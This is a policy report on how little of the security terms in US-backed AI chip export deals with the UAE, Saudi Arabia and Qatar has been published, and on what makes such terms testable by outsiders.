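# Public disclosure of security terms in government-backed AI export agreements

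## What the agreements are and what has been published

In a government-backed AI export agreement, a government negotiates, approves, promotes or finances the export of AI chips, data centres or AI models to another country. The United States has entered into or sponsored several since 2024, mostly with Gulf states. These agreements come with security promises that the chips will stay in their approved locations and that people barred by the US government from using them will not gain access. The public has mostly seen summaries of these promises, often a sentence or two in a press release.

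On 23 November 2026 the U.S. Department of Commerce said it had agreed to authorise the export of up to 300,000 advanced chips to Qatar through 2028 (*Commerce Department Announces SI Partnership Deal with Qatar*, 2026). Up to 100,000 are for QAI, Qatar's national AI company, and up to 200,000 are for data centres in Qatar that American companies operate. The department put the value at tens of billions of dollars.

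The department describes the security requirements in one sentence of the release, calling them "rigorous" and saying they include rules on physical access, remote access and Know Your Customer (KYC) checks, which require a data centre operator to establish who its customers are and who owns them. It adds that its Bureau of Industry and Security will monitor compliance on an ongoing basis. The release does not specify who may enter the buildings, how thoroughly an operator must check a customer, or what happens if somebody breaks a term. It also does not distinguish between the chips for a Qatari state company and those for American operators, although the two raise different concerns.

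The "SI" in the title stands for "Super Intelligence", the term Commerce now uses instead of AI. The Bureau of Industry and Security explained in a footnote to *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) that the change comes from Executive Order 14434. Only the wording has changed, so an "advanced SI semiconductor" is an advanced AI chip. Anyone searching the official record needs both terms, since offices have changed their names too. The export-promotion office that Commerce called the National AI Center in April 2026 now appears on its website as the International Trade Administration's *National SI Center* (2026).

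### Licences and the dangers they address

An export licence is official permission to ship a controlled item to a named recipient, often with conditions. In the United States, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) issues and enforces licences for AI chips under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 (ECRA). Whether a shipment needs a licence can depend on the item, the destination, the recipient and the intended use.

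An export licence permits shipments up to a limit but doesn't require them. EconoTimes' *U.S. Records Show Approvals for More Than 879,000 AI Chips* (2026) reports that on 19 November 2026 the House Foreign Affairs Committee released BIS records of approvals for that many Nvidia and AMD chips, with the entries labelled "Approved, not shipped". Outsiders rarely see such records, because ECRA makes licence information confidential. The chips in the Qatar figure are probably even further from delivery. Commerce has agreed to authorise the exports, which suggests that BIS has yet to issue most of the licences, along with any conditions it attaches.

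The security terms address three dangers: diversion, remote access by barred users, and theft of AI models.

Diversion means that an exported chip reaches a user or country not authorised to have it. Before the Gulf approvals, Washington had blocked major exports of AI chips to the region because it feared they would reach China, according to Morningstar's *Israel, Qatar to Get Up to 500,000 U.S.-Made Chips Combined* (2026). In its November 2026 rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security also named Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil as countries with a higher than normal risk of diversion, and it now requires a licence for advanced chips going there. Companies headquartered in the United States are exempt from the new requirement if they file certain reports.

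Remote access is harder to see, because no chip crosses a border. A company that may not buy the chips rents time on them over a network, from a data centre in a third country. BIS described the problem in *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026): advances in cloud computing have made it increasingly possible to use American computing power from outside the countries that may receive it. (By the bureau's own account, the Treasury and the National Security Council directed and wrote the rule.)

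Under the rule, an exporter now needs a licence if it knows that the chips are going to a data centre that will supply a significant volume of computing power to a company based in Macau or in "Country Group D:5", the American list of countries under an arms embargo, which includes China. If a data centre starts serving such a company after the chips are delivered, its owner or operator must get a licence then. As part of KYC, the Bureau of Industry and Security expects data centres and exporters to look for indirect as well as direct ownership, since a subsidiary in another country may have a Chinese parent company. The rule exempts the recommendation systems that online shops and social media companies run, which the bureau regards as a lesser threat.

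Theft of model weights is a separate risk. Weights are the numbers, set during training, that determine how a model behaves. Anyone who copies them can run the model without paying to train it. A data centre that runs an American company's model must hold the weights on its machines, so an agreement that moves the data centre abroad also moves a copy of the weights into another jurisdiction. Customer checks do little to prevent theft, because the thief may be an employee or an intruder rather than a customer. The Qatar release does not mention weights. Its requirements on physical and remote access may well cover them, but this is a guess, because Commerce has only summarised the terms.

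BIS published the full remote-access rule in the Federal Register, the US government's official journal, and gave the public sixty days to comment. Anyone can therefore read the general law on who may use American chips remotely. The terms for a particular buyer and site are in the agreement with that buyer's government and in the conditions on each licence.

### The Gulf agreements, 2024 to 2026

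Much of the public record concerns the United Arab Emirates and G42, an AI firm in Abu Dhabi. In April 2024 Microsoft and G42 announced a $1.5 billion partnership and an accompanying Intergovernmental Assurance Agreement. The UAE Embassy's *The UAE-US AI & Advanced Tech Partnership* describes the agreement as a set of binding standards on cybersecurity, export controls, data protection and responsible AI, which the parties developed in close consultation with both governments and with direct input from American lawmakers and security officials.

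The embassy's description is a promotional summary, on a page meant to win confidence in the UAE as a home for American technology. It lists four subjects without giving the standards under them. It is also unclear about who the parties are. The agreement's name suggests a treaty of some kind, but the embassy presents it as the basis of a deal between two companies. The embassy also calls the standards binding, but how much that means depends on whom they bind and who could act if G42 fell short, which the embassy does not explain.

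The US and UAE governments announced the US–UAE AI Acceleration Partnership in May 2025, during President Trump's visit to Abu Dhabi. Its centrepiece is a campus of data centres with a planned power supply of five gigawatts, the first 500 megawatts of which were due in 2026. On security, the UAE Embassy writes of a "global benchmark for securing AI models, semiconductors and data", and of aligning the two countries' regulatory standards and security protocols. Unlike the Qatar release, this description includes AI models among the things to protect, but it is still only a summary of aims.

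The number of chips in the 2025 partnership is uncertain. The agreement reportedly lets the UAE import 500,000 advanced Nvidia chips a year, with a fifth of them, or 100,000, for G42, according to Middle East AI News' *US affirms 'ironclad' commitments in UAE AI Agreement*. The first approval Commerce announced for G42 was for about a third of that share.

CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University that studies technology and security, examined the UAE and Saudi partnerships in 2025 and cautiously supported them. It saw a chance to build technical safeguards and American norms into the infrastructure, setting a pattern for later deals. But it also found significant gaps in governance frameworks and oversight mechanisms, and recommended that Washington formalise both. Otherwise, it warned, the projects could use American technology without being aligned with American interests. The brief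 predates all the approvals described below, so it does not cover how BIS has since run the partnerships.

The U.S. Department of Commerce announced those approvals in November 2025. Its *Statement on UAE and Saudi Chip Exports* said that G42 and Humain, Saudi Arabia's national AI company, could each buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 Nvidia Blackwell chips (GB300s). The approvals were conditional on "rigorous security and reporting requirements", and BIS would monitor compliance.

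The statement gives no more detail on security. The department did add that BIS "is engaging with the companies regarding these requirements". The present tense could mean that some requirements were still open when the approval went out, or equally that BIS was explaining terms it had already settled. The difference matters a good deal, because a buyer that already has its approval has less reason to accept an expensive condition.

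In its Qatar release a year later, Commerce wrote that the Qatari requirements are like those in its earlier deals in the region. The earlier statement, on G42 and Humain, gives less detail than the Qatar release, which at least names physical access, remote access and KYC. But the earlier statement mentions reporting, which the Qatar release does not. Every Gulf buyer may have to report, with Commerce simply omitting it this time, or Qatar may have gotten different terms.

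The two announcements also use different units. Commerce measured the G42 and Humain approvals against a named chip, so a buyer who chose a more powerful model would get fewer chips, and one who chose a less powerful model would get more. For Qatar it gave only a number of "advanced chips", without naming a model or a way to convert between models. Chips improve quickly and the authorisation runs through 2028, so the computing power of 300,000 chips could vary widely depending on what Nvidia and its rivals are selling by then. Morningstar compares the 300,000 directly with the earlier 35,000, which is fair for headline numbers but probably understates the growth in computing power if Qatar buys later models.

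The most specific security term in the Gulf record comes from the first meeting of a joint US–UAE working group, on 26 March 2026. Jacob Helberg, the US Under Secretary of State for Economic Affairs, and Mohamed Al Suwaidi, the UAE's investment minister, chaired the meeting. The State Department published a note about it, which Middle East AI News summarised. The American side called its commitments "ironclad". They include the UAE's continued access to American chips as long as it can demonstrate security compliance. The American side also acknowledged progress on what G42 calls its Regulated Technology Environment, a framework for handling sensitive technology that both sides regard as a gold standard. G42 is building it to "jointly agreed security and governance requirements", which include American cybersecurity standards such as NIST SP 800-53.

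SP 800-53, published by the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), is a long public catalogue of security and privacy controls, from passwords to locks on server rooms. An organisation selects the controls that suit its systems. Anyone can look up the controls G42 could choose from, but its actual choices remain unknown. The phrase "jointly agreed" implies that the two governments, or their companies, have a list of requirements.

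The working group also discussed a "common operating picture", which G42 and its American partners were then exploring as an addition. The UAE Embassy has since described it as a pilot. The embassy says the system uses cryptography to track every workload and every "token" (a small unit of text that a model reads or writes) on G42's clusters, and shows American partners in real time whether anyone unauthorised is using the chips. If it works as described, it would be a much stronger check on remote access than a KYC form, because it would monitor chip use directly instead of relying on what customers say about themselves.

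The embassy quotes Helberg calling it "a voluntary framework", which leaves open whether G42 could drop it without losing a licence. The first batch of Nvidia chips had reached the UAE by May 2026, when the ambassador announced the delivery without saying how many chips it included. In July, BIS moved the country into a more trusted export category.

### The San Francisco Declaration

In November 2026 the United States and nine partners signed a broader document, the San Francisco Declaration, under Pax Silica, an American-led initiative on economic security and the supply chains behind AI. Combs (2026), in *UAE signs San Francisco Declaration for safeguarding sensitive AI technology*, lists the other signatories as Australia, India, Israel, Japan, South Korea, Qatar, Singapore, the UAE and the United Kingdom, and says the declaration aims to stop the unauthorised transfer or misuse of technology.

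The fuller press accounts suggest that the San Francisco Declaration is a statement of common purpose. Times of Oman's *US, India and 8 other nations sign San Francisco Declaration* (2026) calls it a "shared understanding" about economic security. *美国与其他九个国家签署保护人工智能技术的宣言* (2026), from the Russian state news agency Sputnik (俄罗斯卫星通讯社), has the longest list of what the signatories mean to protect: the goods, software, materials, knowledge and components in the supply chain, as well as ports, transport networks, communications, energy supply and the digital platforms that manage them. A Russian state outlet is not an ideal source on an American-led pact, though a list like this leaves little room for slant. Radar Digital's *U.S. and nine countries sign agreement on AI security* (2026) reports that the declaration provides for five working groups and imposes no immediate trade restrictions.

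None of this is a security term for a particular export. The accounts describe categories of things to protect, and the working groups are to decide how to protect them. Funding is also unsettled. Bureaucracy Times' *Ten Nations Agree to Secure AI Supply Chains as Questions Remain* (2026) describes a proposed $250 million fund and a $50 million project to verify cargo in Panama, and raises questions about how the governments will finance, carry out and monitor them.

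Singapore's case shows that signing the declaration settles little. It joined as a partner in the same week that BIS listed it among the five countries with a raised risk of diversion. Qatar also signed, and its chip deal followed about a week later. Commerce's release on that deal does not mention the declaration, so a reader cannot tell whether Qatar's promises under one affect its obligations under the other.

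### The American AI Exports Program

The Gulf deals are individual agreements, but Commerce also runs a standing program to promote American AI abroad. An executive order created this program, the American AI Exports Program, in July 2025. Under it, groups of companies, or consortia, offer foreign buyers "full-stack" packages, which include everything from chips to finished applications. In *Department of Commerce Begins Inaugural Call for Proposals* (2026), the U.S. Department of Commerce invited consortia to apply between 1 April and 30 June 2026.

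The International Trade Administration's *American AI Exports Program; Call for Proposals for Pre-Set Consortia* (2026) sets out the rules. The agency, Commerce's export-promotion arm, asks for five layers:

- hardware and related infrastructure, including chips, storage and cloud services
- data pipelines and labelling systems
- AI models and systems
- security and cybersecurity measures for those models and systems
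- applications for particular fields, such as health care or defence

A consortium can apply without a named buyer to join a menu of packages that American officials will present to foreign governments and companies. Packages on the menu may get priority help from American diplomats, priority review of linked export licences, and referrals to federal lenders.

The Export-Import Bank (EXIM), one of those lenders and the government's export credit agency, launched an initiative called ExportAI on 21 May 2026. According to the law firm Pillsbury, EXIM intends it to support exports that Commerce has designated, and support from federal agencies could include loans, loan guarantees and political risk insurance. Each lender keeps its own legal powers and underwriting standards, so a financed export could carry conditions from EXIM on top of those from BIS.

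Companies submitted 78 applications, according to the International Trade Administration's *Commerce Statement on Application Conclusion, Next Steps* (2026). By 17 November Commerce had selected a first group of 33 packages. It planned to open a separate track on 30 November for companies with a specific foreign opportunity in mind, according to the Chinese financial newswire 财联社 in *美国启动AI出口计划 邀请企业提交海外销售方案* (2026). The second track makes the scheme more like the Gulf deals because it starts from real demand in a particular market.

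The call for proposals contains more about security than any of the Gulf releases, but it is mostly a list of things for applicants to describe. Each consortium has to explain the privacy and security measures in its package and which American cybersecurity standards, or comparable frameworks, they would meet. It also has to identify the items, destinations and uses that might raise export-control questions, and describe its compliance programme. It may leave out the end user if it does not yet know who that will be. This is sensible for a package offered to prospective buyers, but it means the agency can designate the package before anybody has checked a customer.

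The firmest rules concern ownership. The International Trade Administration excludes members, subcontractors and local partners based in or controlled by a "country of concern", a category that includes China and Russia. Applicants must also disclose any hardware or related services from such companies. These rules keep certain suppliers out of the package but do not cover the customers who will use the data centre.

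The call sets no minimum for the security measures themselves. Officials weigh a proposal's "national security posture" and its fit with standards such as the NIST Cybersecurity Framework or SP 800-53B, a companion to the catalogue that G42 uses. SP 800-53B sorts the catalogue's controls into baselines for systems of low, moderate and high sensitivity, but the agency does not specify which baseline an exported data centre should meet. The agency also accepts "comparable frameworks appropriate to the target markets", uses no fixed scoring formula, and treats no single factor as necessarily decisive. Some flexibility is hard to avoid when packages may range from a hospital application to a national computing cluster, but two consortia could win the same designation with very different protections.

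The agency intends to make the menu public. But applicants can mark commercial and export-control-sensitive information in their proposals as confidential, and the agency intends to protect it as far as the law permits. A consortium could therefore appear on the menu while the passages about how it would secure its systems remain unpublished.

Designation is also not an export licence, and the agency says that it does not guarantee one. Any security terms that bind the exporter will come later, from BIS. This gives some force to the argument in *It's Not too Late to Fix the AI Exports Program* (Winter-Levy and Tawil, 2026) that the administration should use the programme for economic statecraft and not to wave through deals that companies would have pursued anyway. If the programme does mostly speed up existing deals, it will add little security of its own, and security will depend almost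 entirely on licence conditions that the public does not see.

### What each disclosure contains

The United States is the exporter or lead partner in all of these arrangements. The same question about disclosure could arise for other suppliers, since CSET notes that Chinese companies are extending their cloud infrastructure abroad and improving their own AI chips. Some large exports also become public through company announcements. Nvidia said on 30 November 2026 that its partners plan to use more than 200,000 of its chips in Israel by 2030, and the account Morningstar carried includes no security terms for them.

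The table sets the quantities in each disclosure beside the security terms. "Missing" means missing from the announcements and accounts described above.

| Deal | Quantities disclosed | Security terms disclosed | Missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft–G42 Intergovernmental Assurance Agreement, April 2024 | $1.5 billion partnership; no chip count | Four subject headings: cybersecurity, export controls, data protection, responsible AI | The standards under each heading; who can act on a breach |
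| US–UAE AI Acceleration Partnership, May 2025 | Five-gigawatt campus; 500,000 chips a year, from press reports only | A general aim of aligning regulation and security protocols | Specific duties; an official chip quota |
| G42 and Humain approvals, November 2025 | Equivalent of up to 35,000 GB300 chips for each company | "Rigorous security and reporting requirements"; BIS monitoring | The requirements; what the companies report, and how often |
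| US–UAE working group, March 2026 | None | NIST SP 800-53 among the requirements for G42; a common operating picture under discussion | Which controls apply; the jointly agreed requirements; whether the common operating picture is a licence condition |
| San Francisco Declaration, November 2026 | No chip count; a proposed $250 million fund | Categories of technology and infrastructure to protect; five working groups | Duties on each signatory; how anyone will monitor them |
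| Qatar deal, November 2026 | Up to 300,000 chips through 2028: 100,000 for QAI, 200,000 for US-operated data centres | Physical access, remote access and KYC, by name only; BIS monitoring | Chip models; the standard for access and customer checks; any reporting duty; consequences of a breach |
| American AI Exports Program, first 33 packages, November 2026 | 78 applications, 33 packages; no chip count | Applicants must describe their security measures and the standards those would meet; ownership limits | A minimum standard; the licence conditions for any actual export |

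## What a security term must say before an outsider can test it

A security term is testable if it is precise enough for evidence to show a breach. Commerce calls the requirements on Qatar "rigorous", which is too vague to test. If a reporter found an unlocked side door at a data centre in Doha, Commerce could still call the requirements rigorous, and no outsider could prove it wrong.

To test a security term, an outsider has to be able to read it. But specific wording matters first, because publishing a vague term in full would tell the outsider little more than a press release would.

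### Six elements of a testable term

A complete term settles six things:

- who must comply: the exporter, the data centre's owner, its operator or the buyer's government
- what the term covers: which chips, buildings, models or customers
- the threshold between compliance and breach, such as a number of chips or a named security standard
- who checks, and how often
- what the party under the duty must report, to whom and how soon
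- what happens after a breach

A term that reads "unauthorised users will not have access to the chips" specifies what is covered, but not who has to keep the users out. If a data centre has a local owner, an American operator and a reseller that finds the customers, each could blame the other two. The term also leaves "unauthorised" undefined. It could mean companies on an American blacklist, or any company with a Chinese parent, and the same rental contract might be a breach under one definition and ordinary business under the other.

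The last three elements affect what an outsider can conclude from silence. If nobody has a duty to check, an absence of reported breaches may only mean that nobody looked. If the operator has no duty to report, inspectors learn only what they find during an inspection. If the term sets no consequence, an outsider could prove a breach and still be unable to tell whether the government handled it as agreed, because a fine, a pause in shipments and a private warning would all be consistent with the term.

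A missing threshold is a worse gap than a missing penalty, because the duty still exists without a stated penalty but can't be breached without a threshold. Penalties can also come from other law. Breaking a condition of an export licence violates ECRA, which has its own penalties, so it helps to know whether a term is in the licence or only in the agreement between governments.

### What the published rules require

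BIS has written and published terms of this kind for AI chips several times since 2024, with varying precision.

In 2024 the US Bureau of Industry and Security opened its validated end user programme to data centres. A centre that passes a review in advance can receive controlled chips without a separate licence for each shipment. In *Expansion of Validated End User Authorization* (2024), the bureau promised a review against "detailed and verifiable criteria". Export Compliance Daily's *BIS Expanding Validated End-User Program to Include AI Data Centers* (2024) reported that applicants might have to supply details of their customers, security safeguards and compliance procedures, and that the host government would have to give the US government assurances about the technology. Members of the programme must also let American officials inspect their sites.

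*Supplement No. 8 to Part 748*, from the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), lists the information an applicant must submit and lets BIS ask for more. These are mostly disclosure requirements. BIS then decides whether the answers are good enough, so an outsider can learn what BIS asks but not which answers it would accept.

The AI Diffusion Rule, which the Biden administration issued in January 2025, set some numerical thresholds. It would have let a foreign company that met strict security standards buy computing power equal to 320,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips by 2027, according to Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy (2025), *How to Gauge Whether Trump’s AI Chip Deals With Gulf Countries*, a commentary for the Carnegie Endowment, an American think tank. Trusted American companies could each have put up to 7 per cent of their total computing power in any one country on a long list that included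 the Gulf states. For cybersecurity, the rule relied on FedRAMP High, the American government's strictest set of controls for cloud services that hold unclassified data. It also brought the weights of certain AI models under export control.

Nobody had to follow the rule. Exporters had until 15 May 2025 to comply with most of the changes, according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Tougher Export Controls, New License Exceptions Aim to Protect AI*, but the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) announced that month that it would not enforce them. BIS formally rescinded the rule in November 2026. Officials were able to publish caps and percentages, but the episode left no record of how well anyone could check them.

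Oddly, the most detailed published terms for selling AI chips apply to China. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) ended the presumption that it would refuse exports of Nvidia's H200 and comparable chips to China and Macau. To get a case-by-case review instead, an exporter must, among other things:

- show that the computing power it ships there in a given chip is no more than half of what it has shipped to American customers in the same chip
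- confirm that no military or blacklisted user will get the chips or remote access to them
- pass on the recipient's KYC procedures and describe its physical security
- list the intended remote users who are in Belarus, China, Cuba, Iran, Macau, North Korea, Russia or Venezuela, or whose parent company is
- have an independent laboratory test every shipment before it leaves the United States

The laboratory clause has nearly all six elements. The laboratory must have its headquarters in the United States, do the testing there and hold no stake in any party to the sale. It can test a sample of the chips that it selects itself. The exporter must send BIS the laboratory's certificate before shipping, and if BIS disqualifies the laboratory, the exporter loses the more lenient review until it finds another. The physical security clause is much weaker because it requires only a description and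 sets no minimum. BIS also undertakes to "routinely confirm" what exporters certify, by any method it chooses, but does not say how often.

Commerce's public terms for a rival are far more specific than those for its Gulf partners, though it may well have imposed stricter terms on the partners in private.

The November 2026 interim rule on remote access is 132 pages long, according to *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (Johnson, 2026). The rule requires a licence when a data centre provides more than 12,000,000 TPP to companies based in Macau or the arms-embargoed countries of Country Group D:5, according to the law firm alert *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (Morrison Foerster, 2026). TPP, or total processing performance, is the bureau's measure of a chip's speed, adjusted for the precision of the numbers it works with. The January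 rule treats the H200 as a chip below 21,000 TPP, so it would take more than 570 of them to exceed that threshold.

The limit applies across "linked data centers", sites that share work and data over a network as if they were one, so an operator can't stay under it by spreading a customer's work across several linked sites. Morrison Foerster notes that whoever holds the chips must get a licence after a change of use, even if that company had no part in the original sale. Data centres already serving such customers above the limit got 90 days to obtain a licence.

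An exporter's own duty is harder to test because it depends on the exporter's "knowledge", when it sells the chips, of how the buyer will use them. An outsider can count chips more easily than they can prove what a sales team knew.

The Bureau of Industry and Security lists possible penalties for a breach. Countries that tolerate evasion could face measures including import restrictions and a downgrade in their export status. Foreign companies involved could be placed on the Entity List, the main American trade blacklist, or temporarily banned from receiving exports. But the bureau commits only to considering these penalties and does not specify which breach would lead to which penalty.

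A public text also lets readers correct mistakes about it. Johnson's article says the affected data centres are in embargoed countries, but the rule covers data centres anywhere that serve companies from those countries. If a newspaper made a similar mistake about the Qatar terms, its readers could not catch it.

### Vague and testable wording

The table gives a vague and a testable version of a term for each kind of protection. The wordings are illustrative and don't come from any actual agreement. To be complete, each testable version would also need a clause on checking, reporting and breach. The same clause could be used for all of them. For example, it could require BIS to inspect twice a year, the operator to report any breach within 72 hours, and BIS to stop further shipments until the operator fixes the breach.

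| Subject | Vague wording | Testable wording | Evidence of a breach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Physical security | Access to the site will be strictly controlled | The operator admits to the server halls only people whom BIS has cleared by name, and keeps entry logs for two years | A log, photograph or witness that places an uncleared person in a hall |
| Remote access | Unauthorised users will not have access | The operator provides no computing power to any company with a parent in Country Group D:5 or Macau | Usage logs, invoices or a customer's own account of where it trained a model |
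| KYC | The operator will know its customers | Before opening an account, the operator identifies everyone who owns 10 per cent or more of the customer, up to the ultimate parent, and repeats the check each year | A company register with an owner who is missing from the operator's file |
| Chip counts and location | Chips will remain in approved locations | The buyer keeps no more than 50,000 chips of a named model, at listed addresses, and gives BIS their serial numbers every quarter | A listed chip that turns up elsewhere, or an empty slot where it should be |
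| Model weights | Models will be protected to the highest standards | Any site that holds an American company's weights meets a named security level, which an outside assessor confirms each year | A failed or missing assessment; a stolen copy that investigators trace to the site |
| Ownership and operation | A trusted partner will run the site | No investor from a country of concern owns more than 5 per cent of the operator, and BIS approves any change of operator in advance | A share register, a sale contract or a company filing |

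The hard part of physical security is setting a standard that inspectors can use to judge a site. Tom's Hardware's *US Commerce Department confirms harsh new AI export rules* describes proposed rules that would have divided exports by size. Buyers of up to 1,000 GB300 chips would have had a faster approval process, and medium-sized projects would have had to accept possible on-site inspections by American officials. Clusters of 200,000 or more chips under one operator in one country would have needed assurances between governments. Inspection is a strong check, but officials need an agreed list of requirements to report more than their impressions of a site.

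A KYC term requires an operator to check its customers, while a remote-access term requires it to keep prohibited users off the chips. An operator can do every check properly and still rent chips to a well-disguised front company, or skip the checks and happen to serve only legitimate customers. Proof that a Chinese company had used the chips would therefore show a breach of the remote-access term in the table, but not necessarily of the KYC term. A press release that names both subjects, as the Qatar one does, leaves open whether the operator has promised to keep prohibited users out or only to check its customers.

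The terms of the earlier Gulf deals matter more because general export rules did not previously restrict remote access. According to *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), an alert from the law firm Wiley Rein, BIS issued an opinion in 2009 that providing computing power through the cloud fell outside its regulations, and reaffirmed it in 2014. On that reading, when Commerce approved chips for G42 and Humain in November 2025, only the conditions attached to those approvals, or the agreements behind them, could stop the two companies from renting computing power to Chinese customers. The history is in some dispute, as Morrison Foerster reports that the new rule makes "contestable assertions" about the legal status of such earlier arrangements. Either way, the conditions that would settle whether G42 and Humain could rent to Chinese customers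 are not public.

"Requirements on remote access" could mean a total ban on Chinese customers or a partial one, and officials may not have chosen a total ban. Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy recommend barring Chinese customers from training advanced models remotely and from military or intelligence work, but letting them use foreign cloud services for other purposes, partly to keep them dependent on those services.

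A chip count needs a chip model or a unit such as total processing performance (TPP), a date, and a place. It also needs a rule on replacements. Without one, it is unclear whether a failed chip and its replacement count as one chip or two under the cap, and an outsider who added up customs records could find a breach that wasn't there.

Ownership terms are probably the easiest for an outsider to test, since many countries keep company registers. Such a term can list approved companies, as BIS did when it raised the UAE's export status in July 2026. According to Morgan Lewis' *BIS Upgrades UAE Export Control Status* (2026), the higher status does not give every buyer in the country access to AI chips, because each company still needs its own approval. If the list is public, anyone can compare it with the name on a data centre's lease.

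### Model weights and RAND's security levels

Published rules now barely address the theft of model weights. The November rule removed the export classification that the Diffusion Rule had created for weights. The January rule on China bars a cloud provider from passing on weights trained on the exported chips to anyone the exporter did not name in its licence application, unless BIS agrees. This limits the spread of models that customers train on the chips, but it does not protect an American company's own model when it runs in a foreign data centre.

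A term could name a level on an existing scale. Nevo, Lahav, Karpur and colleagues set one out for the research institute RAND in *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024). It has five levels, and each describes the strongest kind of attacker that a system could probably stop:

| Level | Attacker the system can probably stop |
|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs |
| SL2 | Professional hackers who look for easy targets |
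| SL3 | Criminal syndicates and insiders |
| SL4 | Routine operations by the most capable state hacking organisations |
| SL5 | The top-priority operations of those same organisations |

RAND's security levels differ widely in the attackers they are meant to stop. SL3 is meant to stop about ten experts with several months and up to $1 million, and SL5 about a thousand people with years to work and up to $1 billion. The RAND report also lists protective measures for each level, such as limits on how many people can access the weights and on how fast data can leave the building.

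Unlike "highest standards", "SL4" in an agreement would show that the parties had planned for a foreign intelligence service and not just for criminals. Someone would still have to certify the level, because it is a judgement about what a system can probably withstand. A theft wouldn't prove that a site had fallen below its level, since a site at SL3 might lose its weights to a state while still meeting SL3, and a site with no thefts might not have attracted a serious attacker. An outsider can instead check who assessed the site, when, against which list of measures, and whether it passed.

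### The Common Operating Picture

G42's pilot system, the Common Operating Picture, alerts American partners to unauthorised users in real time, according to the UAE Embassy. It is meant to replace periodic checks with a continuous one. An official with access to it would not need to wait for a quarterly report or rely on the operator's word.

The embassy leaves out details that determine how useful the view is. The system must have some list of authorised users, and if a front company has passed the KYC check, its work will presumably appear as authorised. A chip removed from the cluster produces no workloads to record, so the system would also need an inventory to show where it went. The embassy also doesn't say what an American official does after an alert. Since the framework is voluntary, it may carry no duty to respond and no penalty for switching the system off.

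The system currently shows nothing to anyone outside those partners. The embassy describes no public version, not even a count of alerts. A legislator or researcher knows that somebody may be watching, but can't use what that observer sees. The Common Operating Picture covers one of the six elements, "who checks, and how often", very well, but an outsider still has to take the results on trust.

### Carnegie's indicators for judging a deal

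Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy assumed in May 2025 that many specifics of the Gulf deals would stay undisclosed. They proposed judging the deals by four indicators instead: the number of chips, the main beneficiaries, the security measures and the other side's concessions. They expected some of this information to come out in press reports and the rest to reach only Congress and the executive branch.

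They thought tens of thousands of chips over two to three years would be a manageable risk if the main concern was keeping the most advanced AI development in the United States. More than about 400,000 H100 equivalents over two years would put Saudi or Emirati companies on track to build data centres of the largest class. More than a million for a single company by 2027 could be enough for the world's biggest AI training cluster.

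The Qatar deal is hard to place on this scale. QAI's share is 100,000 chips, but their computing power depends on the model. Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy put Nvidia's GB200 at about 2.5 H100s, so 100,000 of them would be equivalent to about 250,000 H100s. Later chips equivalent to four H100s each would bring the total to 400,000. The benchmarks have also aged. The leading American companies have kept building and the deal runs through 2028, so the same number of chips is probably less alarming now than in 2025.

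The second indicator gives a clearer result. The paper favours sending chips to several companies, or to American firms and their subsidiaries, because Washington has more leverage over an American operator than over a state-backed foreign one. Two-thirds of the Qatar chips are for data centres that American companies will operate, which counts in the deal's favour. The remaining third goes to one national company, an arrangement the paper raises concerns about.

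The paper's security list is close to a set of testable terms. Companies that receive many chips would cut ownership ties with China, Russia and other adversaries and remove equipment from those countries. Large data centres would follow the National Security Agency's guidance on deploying AI securely and meet standards equivalent to those for federal contractors that handle unclassified data. Companies would need American permission before passing chips on, and would report regularly on where the chips are. These terms would be backed by legal guarantees from the host government and by the threat of refusing future licences, which has force because AI chips last only three to five years. The threat works only if officials find out about a breach, so the paper advises against any deal that does not reliably give Washington the information it needs. For Qatar, the release gives only the subjects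 of the security terms, so outsiders cannot check these details.

The concession they most wanted from Gulf states was a limit on investment in Chinese AI and chips. They warned against trading chips for investment pledges, which often include projects already under way. The U.S. Department of Commerce presents the Qatar deal as a follow-up to a May 2025 agreement on economic ties, which includes Qatari investment in America. It values that agreement at $1.2 trillion or more. The department's release mentions no limit on Qatari investment in China.

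### The Qatar sentence, element by element

The security passage in Commerce's release has two sentences, one on the requirements and one on monitoring. The table compares both with the six elements.

| Element | What the release contains | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Who must comply | A deal with the Government of Qatar; QAI and American operators as recipients | Implied: no party has a named duty |
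| What the terms cover | Physical access, remote access and KYC, after the word "including" | Stated by subject only; there may be other subjects |
| Threshold | "Rigorous" | Absent |
| Who checks, and how often | BIS, "on an ongoing basis" | Checker stated; method and frequency absent |
| What the parties must report | Nothing | Implied at most, since BIS needs information from somewhere |
| What happens after a breach | Nothing | Absent |

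The most informative word in the passage is probably "including", because it suggests that the agreement has requirements on other subjects, possibly model weights or chip location. "Ongoing" is vague, since it could describe either a live feed from every cluster or a yearly letter from the operator.

The missing threshold would matter most in practice. Suppose that in 2027 a journalist learns that a Chinese company that is on no blacklist rents 500 H200 chips in a QAI data centre. If it is the only such customer, the total is below the limit in the November rule, so that rule would not require a licence. The Qatar agreement might ban the rental anyway or might follow the general rule. Commerce would know which, but the journalist could not tell whether the rental was a breach, even with the contract, the customer's name and the number of chips.

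## The laws that decide which terms become public

A chip deal can produce both an agreement between governments and licences that BIS issues to exporters. A ban on Chinese customers could be in the Qatar agreement, the licences, or both, and Commerce's announcement does not show which.

Where a term is written matters because each kind of document has its own disclosure law. ECRA requires Commerce to keep licences confidential unless the Secretary decides to release them. The Case-Zablocki Act requires the State Department to publish most international agreements. The same term could therefore be confidential in a licence but have to be published in an agreement, so officials who want to keep a term confidential have a good reason to put it in the licence.

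Neither law directly covers a contract between two companies. The Microsoft–G42 assurance agreement of 2024 may be such a contract, based on the UAE Embassy's description. If so, government files would include only those of its standards that the companies handed over.

### ECRA's confidentiality clause

Subsection (h) of the U.S. Code's *§ 4820. Enforcement* starts with a presumption of openness by letting Commerce withhold information it obtains under ECRA "only to the extent permitted by statute". The same sentence makes a very large exception for information connected with licensing, which "shall be withheld from public disclosure" unless the Secretary determines that its release is "in the national interest".

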